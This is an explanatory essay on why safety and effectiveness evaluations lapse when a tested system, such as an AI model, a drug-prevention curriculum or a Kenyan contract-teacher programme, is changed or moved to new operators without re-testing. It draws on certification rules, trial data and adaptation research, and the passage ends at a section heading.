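# How safety and effectiveness evaluations lapse when a tested system is changed without re-testing

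## What a test result covers and what a later change does to it

Governments, regulators and companies rely on evaluations to decide whether a school programme works, an aircraft is safe to fly or an AI model is fit for release. An evaluation tests one version of a system under stated conditions, but the system usually keeps changing afterwards. Its makers add features, its operators bring it to new users, and different people take over its delivery. If nobody repeats the evaluation, the old result still appears on certificates and in sales brochures, even though nobody has tested the system in its present form.

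In a hypothetical example, a company offers a maths tutoring programme for twelve-year-olds, who do exercises on a tablet while a human tutor reviews their answers once a week. Researchers run a randomised trial in forty schools, and pupils who have the programme do better in the end-of-year test than those who do not. The next year, the company adds a chat function that lets pupils who get stuck ask an AI system for help at any hour. The company still calls the programme "proven" in its brochure. The trial was sound and the chat function may well be an improvement, but the trial tested the programme without it.

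The *configuration* is exactly what the researchers tested, including the system's version, components and settings, the people who deliver it and the conditions of use. A *modification* is any later change to the configuration, whether a new feature, a new user group or a new operator. A test result has *lapsed* when it no longer supports claims about the system in use. To *re-test* is to evaluate the modified configuration. People who rely on the old result without re-testing need a *bridging argument*, meaning reasons for applying that result to the modified system.

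Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, a certificate applies only to the versions and configurations named in the product's certified security specification. The CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?* gives a simple example: when a product is updated from v1.0 to v1.0.1, the certificate does not apply to the new version.

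### From the old result to the changed system

A test shows only that configuration C gave a certain result under conditions K, the surrounding circumstances that the makers do not set, such as how much maths the pupils know when they start. If the makers then change C into D, the test of C does not establish that D gives the same result. That conclusion requires either a test of D or the further premise that C and D are alike in whatever produced the result.

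Cartwright (2013), in *Evidence, Argument and Prediction*, works out this logic for social programmes that move from a trial site to a new place, and it applies equally when the programme itself changes. What a randomised trial can show directly, she argues, is that the programme worked "there, then". Let y(i) be the test score of pupil i, x(i) the amount of tutoring the pupil gets, a a constant, and z(i) everything else that adds to the score:

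y(i) = a + b(i)x(i) + z(i)

The term b(i) is what a unit of tutoring contributes for that one pupil, and it varies, because it stands for all the helping factors that tutoring needs in order to work: a quiet room, a tutor who reads the answers, a pupil who tries the exercise before asking for help. In an ideal trial, random assignment balances the other influences between the groups, and the difference in their average scores comes to

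Exp(b) × (X₁ − X₀)

where X₁ and X₀ are the amounts of tutoring in the two groups and Exp(b) is the average of b over the pupils in the trial. So the trial measures an average over helping factors as they happened to be distributed in those forty schools. A modification that disturbs the helping factors shifts the average, and nothing in the trial data tells anyone by how much.

Cartwright holds that predicting a programme's effect in a new case requires three premises: the programme played a causal role in the trial; if it did so there, it can do so in the new case; and the necessary helping factors are present for at least some people in the new case. A good trial establishes only the first. Even if all three hold, they show only that some people will benefit, not that the gain will be as large as before. *Evidence alone is not enough* (Hardie and Cartwright, 2012) gives the example of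 smaller school classes, which California adopted because of results from Tennessee. Smaller classes require more rooms and a larger number of adequate teachers, and the Tennessee result could not show whether California had either.

Cartwright also holds that a conclusion can have no more warrant than its weakest premise. Her standard is strict, since she accepts a fact as evidence only within a deductively valid argument whose premises are all true. But the same limit applies to probabilities. The chance that all the premises are true is never higher than the chance that the least probable one is, and three independent premises at 90% each have about a 73% chance of all being true.

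The Common Criteria set out a procedure for choosing between a new test and a bridging argument. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) counts new releases, bug-fix patches and moves to different hardware as changes. The developer works out which parts of the original evidence the change affects, runs regression tests (old tests repeated to check whether the change has broken anything) and writes an impact analysis report. If the certification authority judges from the report that the impact is minor, it adds the new version to the existing certificate. If it judges the impact major, an evaluator has to test the changed product, and the authority issues a new certificate. *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, follows a 2024 revision of the international rules and still offers both routes.

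The burden in this procedure rightly falls on the developer who wants to avoid a new evaluation. But the developer also writes the analysis, and one assumption listed in the 2021 rules is that the authority has an appropriate level of trust in the developer.

### Three bridging arguments

People who apply an old test result to a modified system usually argue that the change is too small to matter, that the new part does not interact with the tested parts, or that the mechanism that produced the result is intact. Any of these factual claims can be true, but a trial of the old configuration is not evidence for them.

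Saying that a change is too small to matter is a claim about outcomes, though people tend to defend it by citing the size of the change, such as a few lines of code or two lessons out of ten. Supporting it requires either test results from before and after earlier changes of the same kind, or a comparison of the old and new versions on the same inputs, with a limit set beforehand on how much difference is tolerable. For AI systems that learn from data, the size of a change is a poor guide to its effects. In *AI Impermanence*, Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people who build, audit or study such systems. Interviewees reported that even experts find it hard to say whether new training data will alter a system slightly or substantially, and that some aspects an assessor expects to matter turn out not to. The interviews, conducted from August to November 2022, record professional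 experience, so they are good evidence that practitioners find the judgement difficult, but they don't show how often practitioners get it wrong.

To argue that the chat function does not interact with the rest of the tutoring programme, the company would have to trace everything the two share, including code, data, the pupil's time and the tutor's attention. If a pupil gets correct answers by copying an exercise into the chat, the tutor can no longer see what the pupil has failed to understand. The new part has then disabled a tested one, even though no code is faulty. A diagram of the software would not reveal this. Somebody would have to watch pupils and tutors use both parts together, which is most of the work of a new test.

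The appeal to an *intact mechanism* requires the most knowledge, because comparing average scores does not reveal what the mechanism was. Health researchers call an account of how a programme produces its effects, and in what circumstances, its programme theory. *Framework for the development and evaluation of complex interventions* (Skivington, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) makes developing and testing such a theory one of six core elements of research. It also treats programmes as "events in systems" that have their effects by interacting with their surroundings. If that is right, the mechanism lies partly outside the programme's manual, so checking that the manual still contains the core lessons will not establish whether the mechanism is intact.

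In *Adapting interventions to new contexts*, Moore, Campbell and colleagues (2021) offer guidance on adaptation, meaning a deliberate change to an evidence-based programme to fit a new setting or group. They ask teams to judge whether the changed programme is still consistent with its intended functions and change mechanisms, and then how much re-evaluation the remaining uncertainty warrants. The most useful evidence for these judgements comes from process evaluations, which study how a programme worked in practice as well as whether it did. In one of their examples, Burrow-Sanchez and colleagues adapted a substance abuse group therapy for Latino adolescents. The overall effects were similar to those of the original, but the adapted version worked better for adolescents with a stronger commitment to a Latino ethnic identity. Someone using a bridging argument from the original trial might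 have predicted the average effect correctly but would have missed that difference.

A bridging argument, which applies an earlier test result to a changed system, can be no stronger than the original test. Independent evaluators failed to reproduce the early successes of the Strengthening Families Programme for young people. One possible explanation was that delivery and context differed. Gorman, whom Moore and colleagues cite, suggested instead that flexible analysis and reporting had produced the early successes.

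### Why added features are hard to reason about

In software engineering, a feature interaction occurs when the presence of one feature affects how another behaves. *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* (Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues) describes a classic case from telephony, in which a call to a busy line puts the system into an undefined state if call forwarding and call waiting are both active. Its other example is an e-mail system whose encryption and automatic forwarding features each work as expected when tested alone. When both are active, a computer that receives an encrypted message forwards it in plain text if it lacks the next recipient's encryption key.

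The number of combinations grows quickly as features are added. Ten features that a user can switch on or off form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. An eleventh feature adds ten pairs and another 1,024 configurations, so a team that had tested every configuration of the first ten would have tested half of the new total. Apel and colleagues give the formula 2ⁿ − n − 1 for the number of groups of two or more features that might interact, which is 1,013 for ten features.

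Far fewer interactions actually occur, they point out, or nobody could build systems out of features. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the United States standards agency NIST, reports that one or two factors caused most of the software failures its researchers studied, and that six or fewer caused nearly all of them. Testers can therefore focus on small combinations, and a single test run covers many pairs at once. For ten switches, six configurations are enough to test every pair in all four of its on-off states. One configuration has every switch off. In the other five, each switch is on three times, and no two switches are on in the same three configurations. *How Low Can We Go?* (2025) addresses the general problem of finding the smallest such sample. NIST warns that testing pairs alone is not enough and recommends covering combinations of four to six factors, though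 even this does not guarantee finding every defect.

For conventional software, then, a claim of "no interaction" can rest on tests of combinations up to a stated size. The tutoring company cannot support that claim so easily, because NIST's finding concerns factors that testers can list and failures that they can recognise. Apel and colleagues argue that detecting an interaction requires a specification of what the combined system should do, and nobody has written down what a chat function should do with every question a twelve-year-old might type.

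### A lapsed result and a worse system

Suppose that in the invented trial half of the pupils gained ten points and half gained two, for an average of six. With the chat function, half of the strong gainers might start copying answers, which would cut their gain to two and the average to four. Or the chat might help the weak gainers get through exercises on which they used to give up, which would raise their gain to eight and the average to nine. No pupil in the trial had the chat, so the trial is equally compatible with both outcomes, and its result has lapsed whether the chat helps or harms.

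A lapsed test result is not evidence that the changed system does harm, but a company's confidence that it has improved the product does not make the result valid again. A security patch that closes a known hole makes the product safer in that respect, yet the certificate covers only the vulnerable version until the authority accepts the patched one. Such strict rules can also discourage change. Brecker and colleagues heard that organisations often avoid retraining their AI systems for fear of unwanted changes, and that the expense of reassessing a whole system after each round of learning deters many from using systems that learn continuously.

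### A changed world around an unchanged system

Test results can also lapse when the system itself is unchanged. Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, used a machine-learning model to predict whether a given product would be on the shelf at a given store. In mid-March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic began, customers who had bought toilet paper only occasionally started to stockpile it, along with wipes, hand sanitiser and staple foods. Vanian (2020) reported in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that the accuracy of the company's measure of items found in store fell from 93% to 61%. Shoppers were no longer behaving as they had in the model's training data. In the notation used above, C stayed the same and K changed.

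Instacart changed the model afterwards, to fix the problem. It retrained the model on up to ten days of recent data instead of several weeks, adjusted its settings, and recalculated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours. By June the figure was about 85%, better than in March but still below its level before the drop.

Changes to a system and changes in the world around it call for different safeguards. Someone modifies a system at a particular time, so a rule can require that person to report the modification and either re-test or justify not re-testing. A change in the world may have no author or date, and only continued measurement will catch it. The Common Criteria treat this kind of change separately, through re-assessment, in which evaluators test an unchanged product again because attackers have found new techniques. CCDB states explicitly that the ordinary maintenance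 route gives no assurance against such techniques.

Brecker and colleagues conclude that an AI system's assessment should not be valid for a fixed period, such as three years provided nobody substantially alters the system, because changes in its inputs can invalidate the assessment before the period ends. They suggest setting the period for each system according to how quickly its surroundings change. Altering a system and a change in its surroundings are harder to tell apart when the system keeps learning during use, because changes in the surroundings then modify the system itself.

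### What makes up the configuration of an AI model

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, has a configuration with several parts that can change independently. Its *weights* are the numbers, often many billions, that are set during training and determine how the model responds to an input. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. A *system prompt* is a set of instructions, in ordinary language, that the operator places before every conversation.

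An operator can rewrite the system prompt without changing the model's weights, and the next user may get quite different answers. Someone can then say correctly that "the model has not changed", meaning its weights, even though the configuration has. Developers also sometimes change the weights by fine-tuning a model while keeping its name, interface and system prompt the same.

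## A drug-prevention curriculum altered after its trial: keepin' it REAL in D.A.R.E.

Drug Abuse Resistance Education, or D.A.R.E., began in Los Angeles in 1983 and sends police officers into American schools to teach children how to refuse drugs. It became the country's most widely used programme of its kind, although evaluators repeatedly failed to find that it worked. CrimeSolutions, the US Department of Justice's online register of programme ratings, lists the original 17-lesson curriculum as ineffective. The rating is based on two evaluations, which found no significant difference in drug use between D.A.R.E. pupils and comparison pupils after two years and after five.

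According to *Public Health Implications of Cannabis Legalization*, D.A.R.E. then decided that it was better at distributing lessons than writing them, and looked for a programme that somebody else had already tested. It chose keepin' it REAL, a set of ten lessons for middle-school pupils (roughly ages 11 to 14). REAL stands for refuse, explain, avoid and leave, which are four ways of turning down an offer of drugs.

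### The trial in Phoenix

Michael Hecht, Flavio Marsiglia and colleagues developed the lessons and also ran the trial that established the curriculum's reputation, published as *Culturally grounded substance use prevention* (2003). They randomly assigned 35 middle schools in the Phoenix area of Arizona either to a control group that carried on as before or to one of three versions of the curriculum: one for Mexican-American pupils, one for black and white pupils, and one multicultural. Just over 6,000 pupils took part. About 55% were Mexican or Mexican-American, another 19% were Latinos of other origins, and 82% qualified for help with the cost of school lunches. The trial tested the lessons together with booster activities and a media campaign.

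Pupils reported their use of alcohol, tobacco and cannabis in the past 30 days, both before the lessons and 2, 8 and 14 months after them. The researchers gave the results as *effect sizes*, the differences between treated and untreated groups measured in standard deviations of the outcome. The Mexican-American version had effect sizes on recent substance use of −0.091, −0.127 and −0.168 at the three follow-ups, where a minus sign means less use than in the control group. The other two versions had a significant effect on this measure only at 14 months (−0.149 for the black and white version, −0.159 for the multicultural one).

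These effects are small. If substance use followed a bell curve, an effect size of −0.168 would mean that 57% of the control group used more than the average pupil in the programme, compared with 50% if the lessons had no effect. The real distribution is lopsided because most pupils of that age report no use, but the comparison gives the right order of magnitude. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.29 to −0.04, so the true effect could be close to zero. Results were most consistent for alcohol. *Health education interventions to reduce cannabis and tobacco smoking-related harms among people who use cannabis*, a systematic review, includes an analysis of 3,605 of the pupils that found no effect on cannabis smoking, although an analysis restricted to pupils of Mexican heritage did find one.

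Ten lessons take little school time, and a slight reduction across many pupils may well be worthwhile. But when somebody alters the programme, even a small loss of effectiveness could erase a small effect, and a partial loss is hard to detect. A trial needs four times as many pupils to detect an effect half as large, because the required number rises with the inverse square of the effect size.

### From the tested lessons to a national programme

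In 2006 the National Registry of Evidence-based Programs and Practices, a federal registry, listed keepin' it REAL based on the middle-school research. D.A.R.E. chose it from the registry's highest category, "model programs".

In 2009 D.A.R.E. adopted the middle-school lessons and had uniformed police officers teach them instead of teachers. The lesson topics stayed the same. According to CrimeSolutions, officers train for 80 hours and learn to deliver the curriculum exactly as written. Because the content and age group match the trial, there is a reasonable case for applying its results to the D.A.R.E. version, but that case assumes that it makes no difference who teaches the lessons. Pupils are asked to act out offers of drugs and to talk about how people like them turned such offers down. A thirteen-year-old may be less frank about cannabis with a police officer than with a teacher, or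 may take the officer more seriously. The Phoenix results don't show whether either happens, because no officer taught in that trial.

The elementary-school version followed in 2012 or 2013, depending on the source. Hansen, Beamon and colleagues (2023), in *D.A.R.E./keepin' it REAL elementary curriculum*, describe how D.A.R.E. staff adapted the programme for fifth-graders, aged ten or eleven, with Hecht and Michelle Miller-Day, another of the developers. This time the content changed as well as the instructor. The lessons put more weight on general social and emotional skills, and they cover bullying, which the middle-school lessons do not. Beamon, Henson and colleagues (2023), in *Fidelity of D.A.R.E. Officers' Delivery of "keepin' it REAL"*, add that officers teach the four strategies that REAL stands for (refuse, explain, avoid and leave) only in middle school.

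D.A.R.E. also took the programme to very different pupils. Hansen and colleagues report that more than 6,000 police agencies teach D.A.R.E. programmes to over 1.2 million pupils in the United States. About three-quarters of the Phoenix pupils were Latino, but 85% of the fifth-graders Hansen and colleagues surveyed in nine states were not. A later trial, *Designed Cultural Adaptation and Delivery Quality in Rural Substance Use Prevention* (2018), shows that such a change can affect results. Researchers randomly assigned 39 rural middle schools to the urban multicultural lessons, a version rewritten for rural pupils, or a control group. *Effectiveness of a school-based substance use prevention program taught by police officers in Brazil* (Sanchez, Valente and colleagues, 2021) reports that only the rewritten version reduced drug use, and that it reduced only cigarette use. The rural trial was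 published nine years after D.A.R.E. began adopting the programme nationally.

Meanwhile, the altered versions kept the label "evidence-based" along with the name. The federal register did not distinguish between versions, and D.A.R.E. used the listing to advertise to schools, although the listing was based on trials in middle schools and most D.A.R.E. pupils were in elementary school. In 2016 the US Surgeon General's report on addiction also endorsed keepin' it REAL. Hansen and colleagues write that adopting it "provided D.A.R.E. with an evidence-based program", citing a 2014 *Scientific American* article headlined "The New D.A.R.E. Program – This One Works". They also cite two studies to support their statement that the officer-taught version has shown promise. One of these, published before the D.A.R.E. elementary version existed, tested an earlier set of lessons and had poor results.

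### The developers' own fifth-grade trial

Elek, Wagstaff and Hecht (2010) reported that trial in *Effects of the 5th and 7th Grade Enhanced Versions*. They randomly assigned 29 schools with 1,984 pupils at the start of fifth grade. Schools in the programme taught one of two adapted versions in fifth grade, seventh grade or both, while control schools kept their own prevention programmes. One version also covered acculturation, the process of adjusting to a new culture. Pupils filled in six questionnaires by the end of eighth grade.

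The lessons generally did no better than the control schools' own programmes. Pupils who had them only in fifth grade reported larger increases in substance use than the control pupils, whichever version they were taught. The one encouraging result was that two rounds of the acculturation version worked better than one. In 2008 the team had reported early results from the fifth-grade lessons, which showed no consistent effect on substance use or on the attitudes and skills through which the lessons were supposed to work, such as confidence in refusing.

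The increase is a warning sign, but it does not prove that the lessons did harm. The 29 schools were split into seven groups of about four, so one unusual school could shift a group's average considerably. A trial of that size could also miss a benefit as small as the one in Phoenix.

Even so, the trial weakened the argument that the Phoenix result would apply to an elementary version, two years before D.A.R.E. had one. That argument assumes that lessons that work at age twelve also work at age ten. The developers had tested this assumption themselves, in mostly Hispanic, low-income schools like those in Phoenix, and found no support for it.

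D.A.R.E.'s elementary version needed a new trial. It is a different curriculum from the one that failed earlier, so a defender of D.A.R.E. can fairly say that the failure does not count against it. But it also differs from the Phoenix lessons. If it is similar enough for their good result to apply, it is hard to see why the earlier bad result, which at least came from children of the right age, should not apply too. If neither result applies, the elementary version started with no evidence. Moore and colleagues' guidance on adaptation would also suggest a new trial with this much uncertainty left.

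### What researchers found when they looked at the D.A.R.E. versions

Caputi and McLellan argued this point in a 2017 review. They screened 677 abstracts and found 11 studies that measured substance use after some form of keepin' it REAL. As of April 2016, no published study had evaluated either the middle-school or the elementary version that D.A.R.E. was using. Hecht or Marsiglia had co-written nine of the 11 studies, and five of those nine used data from the single Phoenix trial. The reviewers could not obtain the curricula and had to compare lists of lesson topics, so they could not determine how much D.A.R.E. had changed. They judged the evidence weak but did not conclude that the lessons fail, and they asked for independent randomised trials. Miller-Day and Hecht disputed the criticism in a published reply.

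Day and colleagues (2017) then reported the first data on the officer-taught elementary lessons, from 943 pupils. Miller-Day and Hecht were two of the four authors. According to Sanchez and colleagues, the study compared matched groups without random assignment, and the lessons appeared to improve pupils' resistance to peer pressure, decision-making and confidence in explaining why they would refuse a cigarette. The study did not report effects on drug use. Pupils could improve on these measures after ten lessons and still drink at fourteen, so the study leaves open whether the lessons prevent drug use.

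Hansen and colleagues did measure drug use. In 2018, D.A.R.E. America contracted the University of North Carolina at Greensboro and Prevention Strategies to carry out an evaluation that the paper describes as independent. The team surveyed 6,122 fifth-graders before their lessons, 3,490 in the 2019–20 school year and 2,632 in the next. The pandemic closed schools during the first year, and officers taught almost all the lessons online in the second. Only 2,049 pupils (33.5%) gave usable answers just after the lessons, and 1,486 (24.3%) did a year after the first survey.

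The study had no control group of real pupils. Schools without D.A.R.E. are hard to recruit, the team argues, so it computed a "virtual control" for each pupil from the pooled data of 25 earlier studies. A pupil's answers about intentions, beliefs and friends give a score from 0 to 10, with high scores meaning little inclination to use drugs. The algorithm looks up the percentile at which a child of that age and score stands in the pooled data. It then assumes that the virtual pupil stays at that percentile while growing older, and converts the virtual pupil's score and age in months into a probability p of drinking alcohol in a given month:

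p = eᵗ / (1 + eᵗ), where t = 1.361 − 2.421 × score + 0.014 × score × age

The researchers estimated the numbers in the second formula from the D.A.R.E. pupils' own answers before the lessons.

At the one-year follow-up, 1.77% of the D.A.R.E. pupils reported drinking in the past month, compared with a predicted 9.67% of the virtual controls. Nearly all of this apparent effect, which is far larger than any in Phoenix, comes from the predicted rise among the virtual controls, who started at 2.42%. The rate among the D.A.R.E. pupils had hardly changed from 1.65% at the start.

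In the paper's worked example, most of that rise comes from the formula's age term. The virtual control for a girl aged 127 months, with a score of 8.97, has a 1.2% chance of drinking. Ten months later her score has fallen to 8.73 and her chance is 4.6%. If her score had stayed at 8.97, the formula would still give about 4.1%. The researchers fitted the age term to children in a single school year, which is a fragile basis for predicting how those children would behave a year later. For drunkenness and vaping, the age term is zero to three decimal places, and the real and virtual pupils differ by less than one percentage point.

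Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of pupils was extreme and that those who remained were slightly more conventional than the rest. They also report that scores predicted drinking much less well in this sample than in the pooled data (a correlation of −0.149 against −0.524). The pandemic may also have reduced drinking, since children stuck at home have fewer chances to drink with friends. Very few of the pupils who stayed in the study were drinking a year later, but the study can't show that the lessons were the reason.

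### Randomised trials in São Paulo

Better evidence on officer-taught lessons comes from Brazil, where police teach a translation of the D.A.R.E. versions under the name PROERD. Sanchez and colleagues compared the manuals and found that they differed only in language. In 2019 they ran two randomised trials in 30 public schools in the city of São Paulo, one with 1,727 fifth-graders and the other with 2,303 seventh-graders. Control pupils had no programme. The researchers were university-based and did not help deliver the lessons. A companion paper on secondary outcomes, Valente and Sanchez (2021), *Short-Term Secondary Effects of a School-Based Drug Prevention Program*, lists a grant from FAPESP, the state's public research funder.

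After nine months, with about three-quarters of the pupils still in the study, the researchers found no preventive effect in either grade. For recent drinking among seventh-graders, the odds ratio was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.22), where 1 means no difference between the groups. A standard conversion turns the eight-month effect in Phoenix, −0.127, into an odds ratio of about 0.79, which is outside that interval. The two trials measured substance use differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the São Paulo trial was large enough to detect an effect of the Phoenix size.

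A few results were worse for pupils in the programme. Among seventh-graders who were binge drinking at the start, 24 of 40 in the programme were still doing so at follow-up, compared with 12 of 35 in the control group. Sanchez and colleagues urge caution because the numbers are so small, and this was one of many comparisons. *Implementation fidelity of a Brazilian drug use prevention program and its effect among adolescents* reports that the seventh-grade lessons seemed to raise pupils' intention to smoke and their chances of accepting cannabis, and that the fifth-grade lessons slightly reduced decision-making skills. Day and colleagues had reported an improvement in those skills.

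So much differed from Phoenix that no one can say which differences mattered. Sanchez and colleagues suspect poor cultural fit. The lessons feature school lockers and small cafeteria tables, and in one fifth-grade lesson friends plan to bring wine to a game, although young Brazilians who drink spirits tend to choose vodka or rum. The researchers also worry that officers fill such gaps with stories from police work, because a repressive tone can encourage further use among pupils who have already started. *Social Validity in Spain of the Mantente REAL Prevention Program for Early Adolescents* notes that culturally adapted versions of the original, teacher-taught programme worked in Mexico, Guatemala and Uruguay, and attributes the weaker Brazilian result to police delivery and younger pupils. Age can't explain the seventh-grade result, however, because the developers wrote the original lessons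 for middle-school pupils. That leaves police delivery and the lack of cultural adaptation, but São Paulo had both, so their effects can't be separated. The trials don't prove that the lessons fail in Ohio or Georgia, but they are the only large randomised test described here of police-taught lessons, and they found no benefit.

### Faithful delivery and the current ratings

D.A.R.E. justifies using officers largely by their training, so Beamon and colleagues checked how well officers deliver the lessons. The team, which overlaps with that of Hansen and colleagues, followed ten officers in elementary schools and five in middle schools. Classroom teachers rated each lesson, and pupils rated their own engagement. Officers completed almost all the planned activities. On scales from 0 to 10, teachers rated the quality of delivery at 9.40 in elementary schools and 8.81 in middle schools, and pupils'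 engagement averaged 9.32 and 7.00. Two of the five middle-school officers did poorly on both teachers' and pupils' ratings, and middle-school teachers returned only 62.5% of their forms.

Officers, then, seem to deliver the elementary lessons well, but the Phoenix result supports that version less than the middle-school one. Their 80 hours of training include about 29 on the elementary programme and 11 on the middle-school one. The study had no control group and measured attitudes and skills, not later drug use. High fidelity shows that pupils received the lessons in the manual, which helps a bridging argument only if those lessons work. *Methodological characteristics of evaluative studies of drug prevention programs in Brazil* reports that how faithfully officers there taught the programme made no difference to whether it reduced drug use.

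The developers have also kept changing the original programme. CEBC's *keepin' it REAL (kiR)*, an entry in a clearinghouse of programme evidence, describes multicultural, rural and Spanish versions of the middle-school lessons, and multicultural videos that cover vaping and prescription medication. The Phoenix pupils were taught in the 1998–99 school year, before e-cigarettes were on sale.

CrimeSolutions still rates D.A.R.E. "ineffective", but according to a note on the page, the rating applies only to the curriculum in use from 1983 to 2009. The site's reviewers have also assessed three studies of keepin' it REAL and classed the evidence in each as inconclusive. Critics who cite the "ineffective" rating against the lessons that officers teach now are therefore making the same mistake as supporters who cite the Phoenix trial in their favour, because both are relying on evaluations of different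 lessons.

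## Contract teachers in Kenya and the effects of other programmes after scale-up

Researchers in Kenya came much closer than those in São Paulo to isolating the effect of changing the operator. They had two organisations run the same programme at the same time and randomly assigned schools to each.

The programme supplied primary schools with contract teachers, who are qualified teachers on fixed-term contracts outside the civil service. They cost far less than permanent staff, and they have a reason to work hard if schools renew only the contracts of teachers who perform well. At the start of 2011, Kenya's Ministry of Education was 61,000 teachers short of its target, but it had nearly frozen permanent hiring, and qualified graduates were waiting for posts.

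Contract teachers had raised test scores in earlier trials. In western Kenya, where a non-governmental organisation (NGO) ran the programme, Duflo, Dupas and Kremer found that pupils in contract teachers' classes scored 0.3 standard deviations higher in maths and literacy after 19 months. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, Muralidharan and Sundararaman found a gain of about 0.15 standard deviations across all pupils in schools that received a contract teacher. In 2009 the Kenyan government announced that it would fund contract teachers itself. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial that was meant to guide that plan.

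### The same contract under two operators

The trial ran from June 2010 to October 2011 in 192 state primary schools across all eight provinces. The researchers sorted the schools into groups of three with similar test scores, class sizes and staffing, and drew lots within each group. One school got a contract teacher through the Ministry, another got one through World Vision Kenya (the local branch of an international NGO), and the third got none. Each arm had 64 schools. The contract and timetable were the same under both operators, and a single team tested pupils in English and maths in all three arms.

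The table gives the effects on pupils' combined scores, in standard deviations relative to the control schools.

| Comparison | NGO | Government | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final scores only | 0.153 | 0.124 | 0.029 |
| Final scores, adjusted for each school's earlier scores | 0.184 | 0.021 | 0.163 |
| Change within each school | 0.175 | −0.022 | 0.197 |

Bold and colleagues prefer the two lower rows because the government's schools started ahead. Before any contract teacher arrived, those schools scored 0.13 higher on average than the control schools, while the NGO's schools were level with the control schools. At the end, the government's schools were still about 0.12 ahead, so they had gained nothing, and the NGO's schools had moved 0.15 ahead. The initial gap was not statistically significant. The researchers checked the draw and the test data for flaws, found nothing that worried them,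 and attributed the gap to chance. Correcting for it is reasonable, but the headline result depends on the correction.

The trial is fairly good evidence that the programme did worse under the government than under the NGO, but weaker evidence that it had no effect under the government. The estimated effect in the government arm was 0.021, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.20, which includes the NGO's effect. The gap of 0.163 between the two arms is significant only at the 10% level, though the within-school gap of 0.197 is significant at the usual 5% level.

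The trial needed a control group because comparing scores in the Ministry's schools before and after the contract teachers came would have mixed the teachers' effect with everything else that happened in those two years, including a national teachers' strike a month before the final tests. But a control group alone could not show why the effect was near zero when an earlier trial had found 0.3 standard deviations. The new districts, the different tests or the contract itself could have been responsible. The NGO's schools make those explanations unlikely, because they had the same contract and the same tests, in the same districts, over the same months. Bold and colleagues calculate that the NGO's effect was roughly 0.25 standard deviations per pupil per year, against 0.19 in the earlier Kenyan trial, although the conversion rests on strong assumptions. So the earlier result did carry over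 to new schools, as long as an NGO was in charge.

The trial randomly assigned who managed the teachers but did not vary the size of the programme. In October 2010, four months into the trial, the government gave in to political pressure and hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. Both arms of the trial continued during this expansion, so comparing them can't on its own show whether the Ministry would have done badly at any scale or whether the expansion caused its poor results.

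### Why the teachers achieved less under the government

Bold and colleagues first checked whether the Ministry had hired worse teachers. Its recruits were better educated, as 20% had post-secondary education, compared with 2% of the NGO's. Two-thirds were friends or relatives of existing teachers or school management committee members, compared with 37% under the NGO, which may point to favouritism. But neither difference was significantly related to how much pupils improved.

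Administration explains more of the gap. The Ministry paid its teachers three months late on average and the NGO two months late, and longer delays were associated with smaller gains. At face value, the extra month accounts for about a third of the gap. The Ministry also made monitoring visits to fewer schools (85%, compared with 96% for the NGO). *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, lists classroom attendance as another likely cause. Attendance was 63% under the government and 73% under the NGO, but Bold and colleagues could not distinguish that difference from chance.

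Bold and colleagues also conclude that a political backlash accounts for roughly half of the gap. The national teachers' union fought the hiring of the 18,000 contract teachers with a lawsuit and strikes, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make them all permanent civil servants. The deal did not cover the teachers in the trial, but 38% of those under the Ministry said that the union had represented their interests, compared with 15% of those under the NGO. Teachers who expect a permanent job anyway have less reason to worry about their contract running out. In the government arm, pupils' gains were 0.29 standard deviations smaller where the teacher or the school had had contact with the union, and 0.26 smaller where one of the 18,000 worked in the same school. Neither pattern appeared in the NGO arm.

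This evidence is weaker than the trial's main result. It comes largely from interviews with 111 teachers after the final tests, union contact was not randomly assigned, and both differences are significant only at the 10% level. The contrast between the arms helps, however, because if union contact were merely a sign of a troubled school, gains should have been smaller in the NGO's schools as well.

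The national programme also differed from the trial in its contracts and training. Its 18,000 teachers received non-renewable two-year contracts, which removed the reward for good work, and the government dropped the training that had prepared some school committees to supervise their contract teacher. In the trial, Bold and colleagues had varied this training, the teachers' pay and whether the school or a central office did the hiring. The government's best result, a gain of 0.53 standard deviations, came from schools with trained committees, higher pay and central hiring. The variant most like the national programme had higher pay and central hiring but no training, and its pupils scored 0.25 standard deviations below the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each figure comes from only four schools. Bold and colleagues had no data on what pupils learned from the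 18,000 teachers.

Governments can still run programmes that NGOs have tested. Bold and colleagues cite Kenya's national deworming campaign, which grew out of earlier research, as a success. A deworming tablet has much the same effect whoever hands it out, but a short contract motivates a teacher only if the teacher believes that poor work will end it. That belief depends on who offers the contract.

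### How often programmes change after their trials

McCrabb, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *From trials to communities*, surveyed researchers who had tested programmes on diet, exercise, smoking, alcohol, drugs or sexual health. They contacted researchers from 208 trials and received answers about 104. Other organisations had later taken up 49 of 99 programmes. Researchers answered a follow-up question about 46 of these, and 25 of the 46 (54%) had been changed before they were taken up. The most common changes were adding components and fitting the programme to local services and budgets, each reported for 12 of the 25 programmes. Only three of the 25 had changed their core components because of further testing and research.

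McCrabb and colleagues also asked how the changes had probably affected the programme's effectiveness. Eight authors thought the changes had increased it, eight thought they had diluted it, three thought they had made no difference, and six were unsure. These authors knew the programmes better than almost anyone, yet they did not agree on the direction of the effect. The survey is limited because half of the authors did not reply, and those whose programmes had spread may have been keener to take part.

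Researchers rarely document such changes systematically and still do not know how best to assess their impact, according to Rabin, Kenzie and colleagues (2025) in *Documenting adaptations across the Accelerating Colorectal Cancer Screening and follow-up*. They collected 96 adaptations from eight American research programmes on bowel cancer screening. Teams had made 68% of them before delivery began. One programme counted any departure from the plan as an adaptation, while another counted only deliberate changes meant to improve effectiveness, so their counts are not directly comparable.

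### How much of a trial effect remains at scale

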